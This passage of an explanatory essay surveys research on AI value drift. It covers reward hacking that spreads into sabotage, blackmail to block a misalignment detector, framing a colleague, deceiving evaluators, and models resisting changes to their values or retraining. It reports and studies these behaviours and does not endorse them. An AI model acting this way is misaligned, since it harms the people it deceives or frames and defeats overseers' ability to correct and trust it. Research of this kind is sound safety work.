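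People who look for goals inside a system need evidence beyond its answers. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how well things seem to be going. After 50 models were trained with DPO to pick a particular word over random alternatives, the word's position on this axis rose, even in ordinary sentences, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. This resembles, on a small scale, the agent whose estimate for activity B went up, but liking a word is very different from having a goal.

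In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied reinforcement learning itself, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers have released checkpoints from the whole course of training. The last stage of training rewarded answers that a program could verify. They gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, which test whether a model will reason about avoiding shutdown, copying itself, deceiving people and similar strategies. A judge model graded each response.

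| Checkpoint | Tasks with such reasoning | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Comparing only the model before DPO with the final one would show a fall and miss the rise in between. More than half of the rise came from DPO. The further increase to step 200 may not be real, because it was only six tasks and the researchers' two judges agreed on just 55% of responses at that checkpoint. The later fall is larger and more gradual, and a bigger model in the same family also ended below where it started. However, the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have ended before reaching anything objectionable.

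If the fall is real, reward changed how the model reasons about shutdown and deception, even though no one rewarded that change. The change happened to be one that most people would welcome, but nothing suggests that the model weighed reasons for it, so the next model or the next reward could produce an unwelcome one.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward has also worsened models' behaviour outside the tasks being rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on models that learned reward hacking in coding tasks from the company's production training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training produces bad behaviour in many unrelated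 situations. Anthropic was examining its own training, whereas Mazeika, Bhatia, Alparslan and their colleagues all worked outside the companies whose models they tested.

The same study found that when the training instructions presented the hack as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the bad behaviour didn't spread. This remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable one that Anthropic tried.

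Jose and Stastny, of the non-profit Redwood Research, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. They took 103 coding problems and altered the tests to require wrong answers. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognised each test and printed the expected output. The instructions hinted at these tricks. After at most 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time.

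The researchers then tested the models on matters unrelated to code. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for a legal violation, which would lead the firm to expand the AI trading program. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for detecting misaligned behaviour. An automated auditor also looked for eight other kinds of misconduct. Jose and Stastny averaged the ten results into a score from 0 to 1. Models that had learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that hacked under an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about as low as models that had never learned to hack.

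Reward alone doesn't determine the drift. The tasks, the scoring and the trick that earned the reward were the same in both conditions. If the inoculated models learned to hack sooner, as can happen, they would have received more reward for hacking. The conditions differed in what the hack meant in context. Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, offers one explanation. A model that hacks against its developers' wishes may get there by disregarding those wishes, a habit that applies in many other situations, while a model that hacks because the instructions allow it may get there by following instructions. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody observed which habits the reward strengthened. Inoculation also may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no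 measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack through reinforcement, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every uninoculated run. In another experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did adopt those views when they learned to hack. The researchers conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

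This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use endorsement as a test. As far as any behavioural test could show, the model sincerely approved of reward hacking. Ines in January knew roughly what she was against, but the model's approval before the training didn't predict how the training would change it.

It is less clear whether these models' goals changed. Nobody gave them an argument for blackmail, so they did not change in response to reasons. But a model that has read many stories about villains might only have begun to play one. Jose and Stastny mention earlier work that found internal features for "misaligned personas" that govern emergent misalignment. A change of character could be easier to undo than a change of goals, though either would do the same harm to a person the model frames.

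### Narrower reasoning

Reinforcement can also reduce the variety of what a model writes. Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when many next tokens are likely and low when the model nearly always picks the same one. If the tokens have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

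*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains why entropy tends to fall. Reward makes successful answers more likely, which leaves less probability for everything else. The model then produces fewer new approaches and fewer new successes, so training reinforces a smaller set of habits. Reward can't strengthen an approach that never appears in the sampled answers. If training samples eight answers to each question, an approach with a 2% chance per answer will appear at least once in about 15% of these groups. If its chance falls to 0.2%, it will appear in fewer than 2% of them.

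*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall in entropy mainly to tokens in answers that scored better than expected, and proposes changing how much those tokens count. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that a more obvious remedy, adding a fixed entropy bonus to the training objective, isn't enough to prevent the collapse.

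Lower entropy matters more if the model loses useful answers along with its mistakes, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to think it does. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. Models solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it when given one attempt, but fewer when given many.

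If a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability p, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the original model solves problem X 30% of the time and problem Y 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original 16%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only X.

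The researchers conclude that the trained models' reasoning came from what the original models could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that this is a general limit and claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. The order of problems could matter because if a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, ordinary training will probably never find a success to reward. Practicing on easier problems first might raise the chance to one in a hundred, which is high enough for training to find successes and reward them.

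The count over many attempts has a weakness too, because it rewards guessing. If a wild guess is right 1% of the time, at least one of 256 guesses will be right about 92% of the time. So the 2025 result is good evidence that the training methods of that time mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It is weaker evidence that they removed any abilities, and it doesn't show a limit on what later methods can do.

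Developers may also want shorter reasoning, because every token costs money, and they can subtract a small penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 0.001 per token, and the model usually spends 200 tokens checking its work. If checking corrects 5% of the answers, it adds an average of 0.05 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so training will discourage it. Checking is worth keeping if it corrects 30%. A model trained mostly on easy problems could therefore lose a habit that it needs for hard ones.

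Falling entropy, fewer problems solved over many attempts and shorter reasoning do not amount to avoiding a topic, because a model can show all three and still reason about any topic it is given. For example, a model may habitually solve equations by one method but use another when asked. Owen, by contrast, changed the subject when someone mentioned his bill.

To show that a language model has a thought-suppressing heuristic, researchers would have to show that it leaves out a particular subject even where reasoning about it would help. They could train one copy with a penalty on reasoning about a subject such as whether the tests are fair, and a second copy with an equal penalty on length alone, then give both copies problems where noticing an unfair test earns more reward. If the first copy's reasoning still omitted the question, but it reasoned about it competently when a user raised it,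 the copy would resemble Owen more than a hurried student. If it considered the question once doing so earned more reward, it had only been pruning reasoning that didn't increase its reward.

### Whether further training can undo the change

The natural remedy for a model whose values have drifted is to train it again with better data or a better reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this on political opinions. They chose survey questions that split the Democratic and Republican majorities, and trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two majorities' answers. The versions ranged from always siding with the Republican majority to almost always siding with the Democratic one. They then tried to bring each version back to an even balance.

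A second round of supervised fine-tuning could restore the balance from any starting point with a nearly even mixture of examples. Models trained with DPO kept more of their old preference. A balanced set of examples left them near where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples. The third method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. For some one-sided models, no mixture restored the balance if the training included GRPO.

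The way GRPO works may explain this. If a model gives the Republican answer in all eight samples and the reward now favours the Democratic one, every sample scores 0, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing. It is stuck, like an agent that never tries activity B. Loss of variety can therefore make drift harder to reverse. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it supplies the missing answer. But that also makes it easy to push a model too far, and supervised fine-tuning was among the methods that most exaggerated any imbalance in the examples.

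A model that has reversed its political answers may be easier to change back than a model that gave the same answers all along. Liu and colleagues compared models that sided with the Democrats throughout training with models that first sided with the Republicans and then changed. Among models trained in two stages, partly removing the effect of the last stage flipped about 1% of the consistent models' Democratic answers, compared with 59% for the models that had changed sides. Among those trained in three stages, further training on Republican answers flipped 28% and 83% respectively.

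Some earlier work suggested that a small amount of good data can reverse emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to confirm this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they switched to safe advice, the harmful answers largely disappeared after 40 examples, and training on the risky advice again no longer seemed to misalign the model. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. The training was supervised, so the result may not carry over to reward hacking, but it is a reason to be cautious about any cure tested on only one dataset.

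A model may also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then returns when the context contains certain triggers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks unintended behaviors that models in the Tülu 3 family learned in supervised fine-tuning. Later DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not remove them.

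These experiments mostly treat the model as passive during training. That assumption may become less realistic, because researchers have observed language models acting to keep training from changing their values.

Correcting a model also doesn't correct other models that have already learned from it. Liu and colleagues had their one-sided models answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for a political or religious opinion, but the smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions in every combination the researchers tried. A developer who finds and reverses drift in one model would therefore have to test every model trained on its answers in the meantime.

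## AI systems that keep learning and build their successors

Liu and colleagues found that AI systems can pass on their opinions by accident, and developers now also use them deliberately to help design later systems. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, adds that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

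If this continues, a good value will have to last through many redesigns by systems that may not take that value into account.

### How a good value could drop out

In 2023, Garrett Baker, who writes about AI alignment, imagined a highly capable system that developers train to do well on tests of helpfulness. It ends up with a thousand separate desires, or shards in Turner's sense, and by luck one of them is exactly the concern for people that the developers hoped for. The system builds a successor, which builds another. Baker describes four ways the concern could disappear.

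Baker expects AI systems that build their successors to end up with only the traits that every redesign preserves. Only some traits help a system build successors. Making tools, thinking about how to think, and seeking power are useful for almost any task, so each new system has a use for them. Concern for people is not useful in this way. Each successor may understand it differently, and once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them can push them back towards it.

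*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own descendants, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. In the model, a trait dies out if the systems that have it multiply more slowly in the long run than the population as a whole. Suppose half of all systems care about people and pass this on, but multiply only 0.95 times as fast as the rest because they turn down some profitable work. After 50 generations, the others outnumber them 13 to 1, although nobody deliberately selected against caring.

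Harris's model also shows that Baker's argument depends on people recognising which systems care. While people control the computing power, they could give more of it to those systems, and the trait would then spread. But Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators makes a system more successful than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception. Useful traits also don't always spread, since a line of systems could keep designing worse successors. To prove that success rises to the highest level within reach, Harris has to assume that success has an upper limit and that every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. He also leaves out communication between AI systems, which could change the result.

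A value can also drop out because it is inactive when a decision is made. Baker compares this to people who care about fun but write moral philosophy that hardly mentions it, because they feel they must justify every thought to others. An AI system might be kind whenever it talks to someone, but that motive might never be active while it chooses training data for its successor. It would still care about kindness, just as Owen still cared about the bill he no longer thought about. People who leave something out of one small decision can make up for it in the next, but the design of a successor affects everything the successor does.

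Strong motives may also crowd out weak ones. Baker suspects that the strengths of motives follow a power law, with a few very strong ones and many weak ones. If the second strongest of a thousand motives had half the strength of the strongest, the third a third, and so on, the ten strongest would make up 39% of the total strength and the weakest five hundred only 9%. A successor built to satisfy the strongest few might then lack most of what its designer cared about.

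In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes describes how one motive can eliminate another. He wants both to eat candy and to be healthy. When he isn't hungry, his wish to be healthy can lead him to throw out the candy and make it harder to buy more. Developers might likewise try to give an AI system a balance of motives and find that one has displaced the others. Byrnes doubts that they could predict which one.

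Baker's last mechanism concerns values that depend on a way of thinking. He says that his own values are so closely tied to how he thinks that suddenly making him superintelligent might destroy many of them. For example, part of a woman's loyalty to her friends may be that she never counts the favours she does for them. If an improvement to her thinking made her automatically calculate what she gains and loses from every friendship, she could lose that loyalty without hearing any argument against it.

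The loss of concern for people in these cases is only partly reward-driven drift. Reward determined how strong each motive was and when it became active, but much of the loss comes from selection and from oversights in design. As with drift driven entirely by reward, reflection isn't the cause, because no one concludes that concern for people is a mistake.

These mechanisms are conjectures, and Baker says he wouldn't be surprised if his particular examples never occurred. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for successive updates that move an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. It cites work on emergent misalignment in language models, but cautions that such results don't by themselves establish drift across a series of updates.

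### Ten redesigns

Suppose that a value has a 90% chance of surviving each redesign, whatever happened before. Its chance of surviving ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a value has a 90% chance of surviving each redesign, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 99% chance each time. If a good result depends on three values that each have a 90% chance per redesign, the chance of keeping all three through ten redesigns is about 4% if they survive or fail independently, and about 35% if they always survive or fail together.

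The calculation treats each redesign as an independent random event, which would be reasonable if values disappeared through random copying errors. But *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out that computers can easily correct such errors and that new code comes mostly from computation itself. The losses would therefore come from design decisions, and a system's decisions may well resemble those of the system that designed it.

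This can make the true figure higher. For example, if half of all values are so well established that every redesign keeps them, and the other half each have an 80% chance of surviving each redesign, the average survival rate for the first redesign is still 90%. But a randomly chosen value has a 55% chance of surviving ten redesigns, because the values that survive the early rounds are mostly the well-established ones. A system that has kept a value may also get better at protecting it. If the risk of losing a value starts at 10% and halves with each redesign, the value has an 81% chance of surviving all ten.

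The true figure could also be much lower. A redesign might keep a value but weaken it, making the next redesign more likely to drop it. If the chance of survival starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points with each redesign, the value has less than a 2% chance of surviving ten redesigns. Later redesigns may also be more drastic, since more capable designers can change more at once.

A lost value might also come back. If each redesign has a 50% chance of restoring a value that an earlier one dropped, the system will have it about 83% of the time in the long run. People could also write the value into the system's instructions at every redesign, so the system wouldn't have to inherit it. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) put short statements of values into a coding agent's instructions at every round of a self-improvement loop, and found that the statements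 affected performance on a range of tasks.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tracked the stated values of six language models as they repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, the prompts kept a common core of honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run, GPT-4o went through more than a hundred versions. If each revision had carried a 10% risk of losing a particular value, that value would have had roughly a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting through a hundred revisions.

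That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stayed the same throughout. The same model wrote every version and could put back anything it had left out. Stroganov also measured the text of the prompts, not how the models behaved. And when told to make itself happier, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI by the tenth version.

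### Values that shift on the job

An AI system that keeps learning while people use it can also change without building a successor. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this learning could change the system's values.

In the simplest case, the job rewards the wrong things. Developers can choose the tasks a system trains on before release and leave out those that teach bad habits, but after release the system learns from whatever work it gets. The essay compares such a system to people whose employers reward them for billable hours, and who may become less honest about how they spend their time.

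Suppose a law firm uses an AI system that learns in this way. At first it pads none of its hours, but the firm's rewards favour padding 40% of them, and each week the system moves 5% of the remaining distance towards that figure. After ten weeks it pads 16% of its hours. The developers notice and retrain it until it pads none. Unless the firm's rewards also change, it will be back at 16% after another ten weeks, because those rewards caused the padding. The developers could retrain it every night, as the essay suggests, but the system would depend on this retraining for as long as it did the job.

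This resembles what happened to Ines, whose videos changed a little each evening in response to her viewing figures. The law firm's system could have started padding its hours without ever weighing reasons to do so.

The essay's next cause, *value systematization*, depends more on reasons. An agent comes to see its various values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A utilitarian, for example, starts from ordinary moral feelings and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. An AI system that has to be helpful, honest and harmless will find that these goals sometimes conflict, and it might respond by ranking one above the rest. It might also have to decide what people would want in a situation nobody has considered. Any conclusion it stores will influence its later work.

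Someone who accepts reflective revision might well welcome a system that extended its concern to animals. But the same process could lead another system to an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, in which it tries to end suffering by killing everyone. A system might reach either conclusion by reasoning carefully from its existing values, so even a process that deserves some trust can have a terrible result.

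Values can also spread between copies of a system that share a memory. The essay summarises Alex Mallen's argument that a copy that wants long-term influence has much more reason than one that doesn't to pass its values on to future copies. The causes can also combine. For example, a system might pick up a bad habit at work, reason from it to a general goal, and store that goal where other copies will read it.

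### Whether systems do keep learning in use

Byrnes argued in 2021 that human-level AI would have to keep learning after release. If such a system learns in conversation that it can try differentiating both sides of an equation, it has to update its model of the world to use the idea from then on. It also has to update its value function to learn when the idea is worth trying. Dividing a problem into parts requires the same kind of update. A system whose goal is a better microscope, and which finds that it needs a smaller laser, must start to value the smaller laser. On Byrnes's account, the process that makes the system more capable also changes what it pursues.

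He developed this idea further in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The systems he has in mind need what they learn in the first half of a task to do the second half. He writes that a human mind without constant updating would be like an amnesiac's.

A critic in the discussion of *My AGI Threat Model* thought this implausible. Citing GPT-3, the critic expected developers to do all the training beforehand, on material so varied that the model would learn how to learn. The model could then pick up new ideas from its input text without any change to its weights.

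The critic's prediction better describes the commercial language models of late 2026. Their weights appear to stay fixed between releases, and what they learn in use lasts only if it is saved as text. For example, several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can share a file of notes about a project. But Byrnes was writing about a kind of AI that he thinks doesn't exist yet. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still treats continual learning as central to the problem and denies that recent progress in AI resolves it.

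Stored text can change what a system does, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose one copy of a coding agent writes in the shared notes that the tests are unreliable and not worth fixing. Later copies read this and stop fixing tests. The system including its notes now has a different effective utility function, but anyone can reverse the change by deleting the line. A similar change in the weights would be much harder to find and undo.

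According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google Research has published a method that gives a language model a "sleep" phase. The model holds new information in short-term memory while awake. During sleep, it takes no input, moves what it has learned into new long-term weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. People set the rules for this training, and Google hasn't announced a product that uses the method.

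In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of those weights itself. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best result was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on mathematics problems the model had not seen. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so neither improvements nor drift could build up from one session to the next. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

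Another group reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test about sixfold. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments led by people.

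The kind of learning Byrnes describes exists in laboratories but doesn't seem to have reached the main commercial products. This may matter less than it seems. One reader of his essay expected that if developers updated and rereleased a system often enough, the medium-term effect would be the same as continuous learning.

### Would a capable agent stop its own drift?

The obvious reply to Baker is that a capable agent would prevent all of this. It would understand how it learns and what its successors would be like, and it would reject changes that are bad by the standard of its present goals, as Tomas refused the drug. Omohundro predicts this, and the theorem about realistic agents proves it for perfect planners that know what each change will do.

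Baker accepts that an AI system might notice the change and stop it, but he offers two other possibilities. The first is that the system might notice its values changing and regard this as moral progress. People once thought slavery was just, and most people who now find it abhorrent would call that change an improvement rather than drift. A system that had gradually stopped caring about people might describe its own history the same way, so its approval, like Ines's in December, would be weak evidence that its values had improved.

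Stroganov's experiment gives some reason to doubt that language models judge changes to themselves well. In one revision, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections in its prompt, changed the adjectives, and called the result a "remarkable evolution". xAI's Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this "a genuine step forward". Both Claude models said they were finished in every run, and one said that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". Models therefore differ in their ability to recognise an empty change. All six models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and recognising that an edit does nothing is easier than recognising that it has made one's values worse.

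Checking each step carefully may not be enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can each raise an agent's measured score while its true score falls. The measure is a set of tasks with a time limit, and the true score counts every task the agent would eventually solve. Suppose there are ten tasks:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
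| Original | 3 | 9 |
| After one update | 4 | 8 |
| After two updates | 5 | 7 |
| After three updates | 6 | 6 |

Each update passes the check because the agent solves one more task in time, but the agent can no longer solve two tasks that it used to solve slowly. This can happen without any cheating. The proof is about solving tasks, but values could drift in a similar way. If an agent tests each successor only in short, ordinary situations, it could approve a long series of successors that behave worse and worse in rare situations. A longer test would reveal the loss, but only if the agent had a reason to run it.

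Baker's other possibility is that the agent sees the drift and regrets it but can't stop it, like a superintelligent addict trying to give up heroin. Harris's model suggests one way this could happen to a capable agent. Suppose an agent pauses its own improvement until it is sure its successor will share its values. It keeps those values, but if its caution makes its descendants multiply 0.95 times as fast as their competitors, they will make up a shrinking share of the population. The population's values would then drift even if each agent could stop its own drift.

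The reply to Baker also depends on the word "coherent". An agent with one consistent ranking of outcomes has something definite to protect, but Baker's agent has a thousand desires that became active in different situations. One commenter on his argument, who co-wrote *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, expected this kind of stability to protect only an agent's most central goal. If concern for people ranks somewhere in the middle, the agent might lose it while becoming coherent, just as Byrnes might get rid of his wish for candy because he wishes to be healthy. Once coherent, the agent would be very good at preserving its remaining goals.

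It matters a great deal whether an agent learns to guard its values before or after they change. Baker doubts that the first system to have thoughts that endanger its values will recognise the danger, unless developers have trained it to. Byrnes imagines a system that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. If the system had learned to guard its values before reading the book, it might have checked whether the conclusion followed. If it learned to guard them only afterwards, it would protect its new view of ants and people, and resist anyone who tried to restore the old one.
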